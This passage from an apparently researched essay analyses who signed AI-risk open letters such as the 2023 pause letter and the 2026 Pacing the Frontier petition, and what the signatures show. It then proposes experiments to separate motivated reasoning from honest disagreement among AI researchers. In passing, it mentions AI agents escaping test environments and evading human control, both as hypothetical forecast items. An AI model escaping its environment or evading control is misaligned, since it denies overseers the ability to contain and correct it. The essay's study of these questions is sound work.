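|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI laboratories should stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months | 31,810 |
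| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | More than 350 at launch |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | AI companies should let current and former staff criticise them over risks | 13 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 soon after launch |
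| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386 |

Only signers of the extinction statement endorse a claim about extinction itself, and even they needn't think the risk is high. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign it, just as someone who thinks nuclear war is unlikely can still want governments to work hard to prevent it. The other four statements are about policy. A researcher can believe the danger is real but reject the policy, or support the policy for a different reason.

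### Who organised the statements and who signed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, wrote the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publishing it. Anyone could then add their name online. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 within two months, but the institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) shows 31,810, perhaps because the institute did not count names it couldn't verify.

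Some of the early signatures were false. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter got onto social media too soon and people maliciously added others' names to the list. Yann LeCun's name was added this way, though he said he disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

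Those names included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, whose signature Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Many of the leading signatories were academics. Some DeepMind researchers signed, but few other signatories worked at the companies that would have had to pause. Elon Musk also signed, in the month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A pause at the leading laboratories would have given xAI time to catch up, so signing can help a person's interests as well as harm them.

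The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised the extinction statement. It asked signatories to confirm their work email addresses and published only the names it considered notable enough, to give the statement more authority. The list therefore can't show whether senior researchers worry more than junior ones. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but LeCun did not.

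Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI or still did. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They mentioned extinction as one possible result of losing control of AI, but their request was for protection for critics.

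The Future of Life Institute also organised the superintelligence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not sign. Because so many signatories came from outside machine learning, the total does not measure opinion among researchers in the field.

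Pacing the Frontier is the most useful of the five for this question, because only employees of AI companies could sign. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that employees had been circulating the petition before its launch, by which time staff at nearly a dozen firms had signed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) counted 1,273 verified signatories two days after the launch.

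The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on launch day has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines and Anthropic's chief science officer, as well as recruiters, an account executive and a content producer.

Some signatories build the most general systems. At least seven included pretraining in their job title, and at least five included reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards. But most signatories gave only their employer or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which covers engineers as well as researchers, so the list cannot show whether safety researchers signed at a higher rate than people who make models more capable.

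### Why people signed the pause letter

In spring 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with their university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. They wrote the study for a course, and it has not been peer-reviewed.

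Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

The interviewees signed to draw attention to the subject. Some hoped to reach regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. All the interviewees agreed that AI development was moving too fast, but they disagreed about why that mattered. Vardi worried about phishing emails and political polarisation, and said "Doomsday is not upon us". Most interviewees brought up job losses. Others talked about people becoming attached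 to chatbots, or about the power of a few companies.

A few signatories did have extinction in mind. James Koppel, who had done research on programming tools, argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, described how a system can optimise the objective people gave it and produce something they never wanted. This is close to Russell's argument, and Barto's own life's work is a method for optimising objectives. But Barto also talked about propaganda and careless engineering, so we can't tell even from his signature how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

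Struckman and Kupiec conclude that most of their respondents did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. That may not be true of all the signatories, because only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and those who signed with reservations may have been especially keen to explain them. Early signatories also differ from the thousands who found the letter online. Still, the interviews make it unsafe to assume that everyone who signed believes AI could destroy humanity.

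The comments on Pacing the Frontier vary in the same way. The Decoder notes that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

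The organisers probably got such broad support by keeping the wording vague. The text warns of "a real risk" that AI will develop too fast for people to understand or control, and mentions "emerging risks" without naming them. Nate Soares complained that signatories could take "emerging risks" to mean the end of humanity while other readers thought of hacking incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a call to stop would have lost many signatures. A longer list of signatures can therefore result from weaker wording rather than greater concern.

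### Asked, in agreement and willing

People sign a statement only if someone asks them or they come across it, they agree with the text, and they are willing to say so in public. For any group of researchers:

signing rate = share asked × share of those who agree × share of those who are also willing to sign

Two groups can hold the same opinions and still sign at very different rates. In this made-up example, half of each group agrees with the statement.

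| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to sign | 60% | 20% |
| Agree with the text | 50% | 50% |
| Willing to sign, among those who agree | 50% | 20% |
| Signing rate | 15% | 2% |

Group A signs at more than seven times the rate of group B, although the two groups are equally likely to agree with the statement. The difference comes from the organiser's contacts and people's fear of speaking out. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that group B was dismissing the risk, and if group B also had more money at stake, the result would look like good evidence for the defensiveness hypothesis.

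Organisers contact some researchers much more than others. The Future of Life Institute wrote to researchers it hoped would sign. Employees who circulate a petition at work send it first to colleagues they know, who may share their worries. thezvi thought the organisers of Pacing the Frontier had concentrated on the more prominent staff. If so, the list has many senior names partly because of whom they asked.

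Anonymous signatures roughly indicate how willingness to be named varies between companies. Of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list, 267 gave their employer but withheld their names. By a rough count, they made up 35% of Google's signatories, 24% of Anthropic's and 17% of OpenAI's. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly endorsed the statement. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely, so its staff may have been less sure how their managers would react.

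That explanation doesn't fit Meta, where only about 18% of signatories were anonymous even though Mark Zuckerberg was attacking his rivals' gloominess that day. The Meta figure is less certain because it covers only 62 signatories, and whole groups of colleagues may have decided together. The count also leaves out the people we would most like to know about, those who agreed with the text but wouldn't sign even anonymously.

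### What share of the staff signed

Whether more than a thousand signatures is a large share of the profession depends on how many people could have signed. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
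| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Both columns of counts are approximate. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count someone twice if their job title also contains the name. The LinkedIn counts include people who have left without updating their profiles and miss people who have no profile. Google's figure is the least reliable. Its parent company has more than 180,000 employees, and some of the signatories worked outside DeepMind, for example in Google's cloud business. Dividing the 199 signatures by 180,000 gives about 0.1% instead of 1.9%.

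The share of Anthropic's staff who signed is easier to estimate. Its employees made up 47% of the signatories at launch. If that proportion stayed the same until the total reached 1,386, about 651 employees signed, or 11.7% of LinkedIn's staff count. If the true staff count was up to 30% higher or lower, the share was between 9% and 17%.

Even that range covers the whole company, including its sales staff and recruiters. The share of researchers who signed could be far higher, but we can't calculate it from the list. If 400 of Anthropic's signatories were researchers, to use an invented figure, they would be 40% of a research staff of 1,000 but 13% of a research staff of 3,000.

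Unlike surveys, open letters have no invitation list and no way to record disagreement, so if 12% of Anthropic's staff signed one, the share who agreed with the text could be anywhere from about 12% to 100%. It could also be slightly below 12%, because some people sign statements they mostly disagree with, as Vardi did.

In Trask's figures, Anthropic's staff signed at about five times the rate of Google's. This doesn't prove that they were more worried, since the signing rates of the made-up groups differed by an even larger factor with no difference in belief. Other evidence, such as Anthropic's history, suggests that its staff are unusually concerned, but the signing rates add little to that evidence.

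### People who did not sign

Altman is not on the launch-day list of signatories for Pacing the Frontier. The next day, he told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His stated position was therefore not dismissive, despite his absence from the list.

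Some people don't sign because they think a statement is too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Others may accept the danger but think a pause would help China, or dislike the organisers. Many are never asked to sign. None of these lists records who read the text and rejected its claim about risk, so we can't use them to count non-signatories as dismissive.

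Letters on the other side are better evidence of dismissal, because people actively signed them. The British Computer Society organised one in July 2023 that said AI is not an existential threat to humanity, and more than 1,300 people signed it. They included academics and many people from business and the wider technology profession. The society represents people who work in computing, so its members had some stake in AI's reputation. But it could also easily have found people who honestly thought the fears were exaggerated, and the list doesn't distinguish them from people who were protecting that reputation.

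Mozilla published a statement that October in favour of openly available AI models, and LeCun and Andrew Ng signed it. The signatories argued that tight, proprietary control of powerful models was not the only way to protect society from serious harm. This position suited LeCun's employer, Meta, which released its models openly. But someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% could also have signed if they thought open research was the best way to find dangerous flaws.

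The same is true of the open-weights letter of July 2026, which concerned models that anybody can download and run. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed it only days before Pacing the Frontier appeared. The software developer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic was notably absent. Companies took sides on how openly to release models, which is a different question from how dangerous those models might become.

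A sharp early reply to the pause letter came from four researchers with little reason to protect AI companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and Google had forced out Gebru and Mitchell after a dispute over it. In March 2023 they accused the letter's supporters of exaggerating what AI could do and neglecting the people it was already harming, such as badly paid data workers.

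They dismissed the fear of powerful digital minds but wanted much stricter rules for the industry, so a wish to shield it can't explain their dismissal. A supporter of the defensiveness hypothesis could reply that these critics' research on present harms competes with work on extinction risk for attention and money. But if the hypothesis covers both the industry's researchers and its critics, it can no longer explain who doubts the risk and who doesn't.

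### Whether signatories defied their employers

The signatories of Pacing the Frontier risked very little by publicly calling their own work dangerous, at least at the two companies where three quarters of them worked. If more than a thousand people had acted against their own interests by signing, the list would be strong evidence against the defensiveness hypothesis.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive and four other co-founders signed it. Axios notes that in early June, nearly eight weeks before the launch, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with company policy and with their chief executive. Some may have felt pressure to sign, since colleagues could see who was on the list.

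Signatories also had little to lose by making this request. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and the tools they wanted would take time to develop. The possibility of future US government support for an international effort did not lower the value of anyone's shares. The signatories also cite intense competitive pressure to explain why no company can be expected to stop alone. An employee who accepts that AI is dangerous but needs a reason to keep building it could use that explanation.

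Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories who run AI companies: "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The Next Web, which collected these objections, calls the second one "a charge, not a proven motive". Neither objection shows that the signatories were insincere. A frightened employee and one who merely wanted to support the company would both have had good reason to sign, so a signature does little to distinguish the two.

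The list still counts slightly against the simplest form of the defensiveness hypothesis, because people with a stake endorsed the idea that their systems could escape control. But the hypothesis assumes that people lose something by admitting the danger. Employees lose little by admitting it after their chief executive has, so we learn little from their signatures about how they would respond to a risk claim that did threaten their income.

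Signatures from Meta are more informative. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the day that Zuckerberg called rival laboratories' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Zhao commented that AI might be progressing faster than society was ready for and would bring unprecedented safety risks. He and the 61 colleagues who signed at least departed from their chief executive's public message. But Zuckerberg was criticizing tight control of AI, not this petition, and a chief scientist probably knows how much public disagreement his company will tolerate.

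The "right to warn" letter is the clearest case of people acting against an employer's interests. Its signatories accused AI companies of having financial incentives to avoid oversight and asked them to give up agreements that silenced critics. Four current OpenAI employees signed, all anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory who still worked at one of the three companies. The four OpenAI employees took the risk seriously despite having a great deal to lose, so their stake affected what they would say in public without making them dismiss the danger. Four people can't represent a company, but the case shows that people may not sign publicly because they fear the consequences, not because they doubt the risk.

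### What the lists establish

A few sincere signatories are enough to refute the claim that machine learning researchers uniformly dismiss catastrophic risk. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three frontier laboratories signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Three years later, the research heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta endorsed a warning that AI could develop beyond human control. Some signatories may have had mixed motives, but it is implausible that none of them meant it. They also included pretraining staff, so concern at these companies is not limited to safety teams.

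The lists overlap with other evidence of concern at the frontier laboratories. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks, Jason Wolfe and Mary Phuong, who have all spoken individually about the danger, also signed Pacing the Frontier, as did Nanda. Treating their interviews and signatures as separate evidence would count the same people twice.

People who allege defensive dismissal mostly mean the researchers who put the risk near zero, not every researcher. Those researchers had little reason to sign any of the five statements, so a study of why they reject the risk would have to start with people who did not sign.

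## How a study could separate motive from honest disagreement

Even a large, accurately measured gap between two groups of researchers wouldn't show that motive caused it. People who start with different opinions can honestly respond to the same evidence in different ways, which looks just like defensiveness from outside. A better study would change what people stand to lose while keeping the evidence the same. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI researchers, so the closest evidence comes from studies of voters, psychologists and other groups.

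### Two honest readers of one study

Suppose a new study reports that advanced AI will be hard to control. Before reading it, Ana put the chance of this at 10% and Ben put it at 80%, and both thought the study was as likely to be sound as flawed. Neither has anything to lose. They agree that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, while a flawed one reports "hard to control" half the time, whatever the truth is.

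Ana would expect a sound study to report "hard to control" only 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). A flawed study would do so 50% of the time, so for her the report is itself a sign of a flaw. By Bayes' theorem:

P(sound, given the report) = 0.5 × 0.18 ÷ (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.26

Ben would expect the report from a sound study 74% of the time, so the same calculation makes him trust the study more.

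| | Ana before | Ana after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be hard to control | 10% | 21% | 80% | 90% |
| The study is sound | 50% | 26% | 50% | 60% |

Ana and Ben followed the same rule and reached different conclusions only because they started with different opinions. If Ana worked for an AI company and Ben for a university, an observer might still conclude that she was finding fault with the study to protect her job.

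Carl, unlike Ana, is defensive. The evidence he has seen supports even odds that AI will be hard to control, but he would hate this to be true, so he lowers his odds to 1:9, or 10%. From then on he gives the same answers as Ana, because any new evidence changes their odds by the same factor.

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, argues that in a natural way of modelling wishes, anyone with a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. Under this model, comparing how groups respond to evidence can't detect motive. This doesn't support sceptics of the defensiveness hypothesis either, because showing that an honest person could have given the same answers isn't evidence of honesty.

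Field randomly varied which text AI researchers read but not what they stood to lose, so the experiment could not have revealed a motive even if none of them had changed their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which studied a Harvard talk, has the same limitation.

### Why random assignment is not enough

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes two common experiments on political bias. In one, everyone reads about the same study methods, but some people learn that the study reached a conclusion they like and others a conclusion they dislike. In the other, everyone gets the same information, but some see it endorsed by a friendly source and others by an unfriendly one.

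Both designs break what statisticians call the excludability assumption, that random assignment affects the answers only through the factor under test. Switching a study's conclusion changes both how welcome it is and how well it fits what the reader already believes. Even with no motive, Ana would have put the chance that the study was sound at 62% instead of 26% if it had reported that AI will be easy to control. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace the problem back to at least 1993 and cite Druckman and McGrath (2019) as another discussion of it.

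Research on gender bias shows how a group difference can mislead. *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence* (Shanks, Coles and Yeo, 2024) describes experiments by Handley and colleagues in which people rated a summary of a study that had found bias against women in science. Men rated it lower than women did, both among 205 members of the public and among 205 university faculty. The gap averaged 0.37 standard deviations across three experiments. Handley and colleagues interpreted this as confirmation bias, but men may have expected less gender bias to begin with.

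Shanks and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 1,171 members of the public and added a summary on an unrelated subject, to check whether men are harsher judges in general. They found no effect of gender on how people received the evidence of bias. They did not test faculty, so the original result for academics could still be right. Xiao and colleagues did find a gender gap, of about 0.22 standard deviations. Where gender predicted the ratings, it no longer did once they controlled for people's moral commitment to gender equality. A gap between AI companies and universities could likewise come from values that have little to do with a person's job.

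### Varying blame and restrictions

Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that researchers now mostly agree that a test of motivated reasoning must manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly. With AI researchers, an experimenter could give everyone the same evidence that AI agents evade human control, followed by one of two randomly assigned final paragraphs. In one version, the builders of general systems are to blame and the government should restrict their research. In the other, the remedy is better security at data centres, and researchers carry on as before. Everyone then estimates the probability of catastrophe.

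If researchers who read the version with blame and restrictions gave lower estimates, that would support defensiveness as the explanation, especially if the ending did not change the estimates of people outside the field. Blame might be threatening even when no money is involved. *Bounded research ethicality* reports that researchers rate themselves and their field as better than others at following good research practice, so many have a favourable view of themselves and their field to protect.

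The main weakness of this design is that readers may learn something from the ending. A researcher might assume that a writer who demands restrictions is a campaigner, and honestly trust the evidence less. One solution is to tell participants that a lottery decided which research area would face restrictions first, because the result of a lottery isn't evidence about the danger or the writer.

A study could also tell all participants that their own area would face restrictions, but tell half of them before they read the evidence and half afterwards. Both halves end up with the same information, so a reader unaffected by motive should reach the same estimate either way. If those who read about the restrictions first end up less worried, the threat has probably affected how they processed the evidence.

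Little and Nunnari used this method with US ballot propositions. In one experiment, they randomly varied which party's supporters had endorsed a proposition, and whether participants learned this before or after reading reasons for and against it. An endorsement from their own party influenced people more than twice as much as a reason in favour, but the order made no difference. People may simply have trusted their party's judgement.

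In another experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% when they knew their side from the start. The increase of about five points suggests that people read the information differently once they knew what they had to defend. About half of this extra difference had already appeared in people's opinions while they were still reading.

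Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to motive, because people remember the beginning and end of a text better than the middle. Little and Nunnari reduced this problem by always putting the crucial fact first or last. A version for AI researchers should also include people who read, in both orders, about restrictions on a field other than their own.

Little and Nunnari found no sign that party loyalty caused motivated reasoning, but they did find signs that having to argue caused it. They speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. If AI researchers are similar, the most biased may be those who debate the risk in public, on either side, and a comparison of employers would miss them.

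The experimenter should also record private estimates and public comments separately. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* proposes that people publicly criticize findings that harm their group in order to defend its image. A researcher could attack a risk argument online for this reason while privately finding it plausible.

### How psychologists responded to unwelcome results

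*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021) measured how 1,096 psychologists changed their minds when other laboratories repeated experiments from their discipline. Before the new results were available, the psychologists read summaries of the original studies and estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. They gave their estimates again after seeing the results.

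The psychologists changed their minds as much as they had predicted, but less than they should have under a Bayesian model that assumed they trusted the new results. The researchers found no evidence that personal investment made psychologists update less, or that they became more critical of a replication when criticizing it would have preserved their earlier beliefs.

This counts against assuming that scientists usually dismiss findings that threaten their work. But the researchers did not assign investment at random. Also, a psychologist who accepts that a famous effect is small gives up much less than an AI researcher who accepts that the whole field may be dangerous. Recording opinions before the evidence arrives is still worth copying, since it shows what people believed beforehand.

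### Self-affirmation

Self-affirmation is an exercise in which people write about a value that matters to them, such as family or music. This is meant to remind them of another source of self-worth, so that they have less need to defend their professional image. An experimenter could ask half of a group of AI researchers to write about such a value and the other half to write about one that matters little to them, then give everyone the same argument about AI risk.

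If defensiveness lowers researchers' estimates of AI risk, those who complete a self-affirmation exercise should end up more concerned than those who don't. The effect should be larger among researchers who build general systems, and it should disappear when the text they read isn't threatening.

The design fails if the exercise only puts people in an agreeable mood, because they would then accept bad arguments as readily as good ones. Giving some participants a weak argument would test for this. A null result would be hard to interpret, because ten minutes of writing about music may do little for someone whose identity depends on a life's work in machine learning. The exercise also addresses only threats to self-image, so the design can't test whether income influences people's views.

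### Payment for accurate forecasts

Researchers can't be paid for correctly forecasting extinction, but an experimenter could ask them about related events that will be settled soon, such as how many companies will report in the next six months that an AI agent escaped its test environment. The experimenter would pay half of the researchers a flat fee and the other half a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus makes researchers with more at stake predict more incidents, and has less effect on the others, those with more at stake probably lean towards comforting answers when there is no bonus.

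The bonus might change nothing even if researchers are defensive. They may sincerely believe the comforting answer, and a few hundred dollars is little compared with shares worth millions. Once the answers are known, the experimenter can check whether people with more at stake underestimated the number of incidents more than others did. But a single surprising event could make many forecasts wrong in the same direction, so this check needs several years of questions.

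In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler describes a way to test for motive without waiting to learn the right answer. Participants first give their median guess, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the truth is above or below that number, and judge whether the message is correct. By the participant's own estimate, a source that always tells the truth would send "above" half the time, and so would one that always lies, so the message gives no reason to trust or distrust the source. Participants still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

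AI researchers could do the same with the number of escaped agents. Those who trust "below" more than "above" would show a preference for good news. But this would miss people like Carl, whose wishes have already shifted their median and who may then treat both messages alike.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues tested whether clever people, a group that includes most AI researchers, are better at finding excuses for what they want to believe. They compared people's conclusions about politics with those of an unbiased Bayesian. More analytic thinkers came closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little sign that their ability increased political bias.

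### Following people through job changes

A long-term study could ask the same researchers every six months for their probability of catastrophe, their technical forecasts, their employer and the rough value of their shares. Some of them would join frontier laboratories and others would leave. If working there makes people defensive, their estimates of catastrophe should fall after they join and recover after they leave and sell their shares. If laboratory staff instead differ from other researchers because of selection, their estimates should already differ before they join.

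The main weakness is that people often change jobs because their opinions are already changing. A researcher who is starting to find the risk arguments silly may apply to an AI company for that reason, and would have become less concerned even without the job. Comparing people who accepted an offer with people who declined one would help only a little, since their opinions may also explain that choice.

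A new job also brings new knowledge. Independent evaluators who test unreleased models for the laboratories but own no shares in them would make a useful comparison, because they see much of the same technology and have less to lose. Comparing employees before and after they sell their shares would also help, since a sale removes much of their financial stake without adding to their knowledge of AI. But those who sell early may be the ones who have started to worry about the company's future.

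### Estimating private opinion

Employees may hide their opinions even in a survey that promises anonymity. In a list experiment, half of the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "my company's work could cause human extinction". If the average count is 1.9 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, about 40% of participants agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which participants do.

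Suppose only 15% of the staff agreed when asked directly. The difference would suggest that many were hiding their concern out of fear of speaking out, rather than dismissing the risk defensively. If 60% had agreed when asked directly, people would seem to be exaggerating their concern, as the promotion explanation predicts. For defensive researchers and honest sceptics alike, the two methods should give similar results, because both groups sincerely believe that the risk is low. A list experiment can therefore rule out silence as the reason for low stated concern, but it can't identify motive without one of the other designs.

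Its main practical problem is noise. With 390 people per list and counts that typically vary by about one statement, the 40% estimate would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 points for a direct question to the same 780 people. Anyone who agrees with all five statements also reveals their opinion, so the harmless statements have to be chosen carefully.

### How many researchers a study needs

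Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The number of people per group needed to detect this gap is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The whole study would need about 780 people. For an effect of the same size (0.2 standard deviations), Shanks and colleagues planned on 620, which matches a test for a difference in only one direction.

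Smaller studies can reliably detect only larger gaps.

| People per group | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 25 | 40 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 250 | 13 points |
| 390 | 10 points |

Earlier studies have recruited far fewer frontier employees than this, with no more than about two dozen in any of the interview studies or the Delphi panel. Field sent 1,090 emails and got answers from only about 14 people in industry of any kind. At that rate, recruiting 390 people would take about 30,000 invitations. Pacing the Frontier suggests that large numbers are possible when employers approve, but signing a petition takes less time than taking part in an experiment.

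If the frontier laboratories employed 5,000 researchers, to use an invented figure again, and 10% agreed to take part, a study would have 500 people. That is enough to compare them with academics, who are easier to recruit. With 1,000 academics, about 240 frontier researchers would be enough to detect a ten-point gap. But this would be another gap between groups, and it would be hard to interpret for all the reasons that Ana and Ben illustrate.

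An experiment that varies blame within the laboratories would need 780 participants, all of them frontier staff. An experiment to show that blame lowers researchers' estimates by ten points more than outsiders' would need about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total, half of them frontier researchers.

Asking participants for a numerical estimate both before and after they read the text would reduce the sample sizes needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first cuts the sample to 36% of its original size (1 − 0.8²), or about 140 people per group for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment within the laboratories would then need about 280 people, which seems achievable if at least one large company helps to recruit them. The company's involvement could make staff more careful about what they say, so an outside team should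 hold the answers.

### Checking a new claim

These questions help in judging a claim that survey data prove or refute defensiveness.

- Did the researchers commit to a prediction before they saw the answers, including which groups should worry less?
- What did the groups believe before they took their present jobs, and how well do they know the risk arguments?
- Did the study change what people stood to lose? If it only compared groups, it can show a gap but not the motive behind it.
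- Could participants have learned something about the evidence from whatever the researchers changed?
- How many people were in the smallest group, and how large a gap could the study have missed?
- Did people give their answers privately, or where an employer or colleague could see them?
- If the claim is that sceptics are not defensive, is there any evidence beyond the fact that an honest person could have given the same answers?
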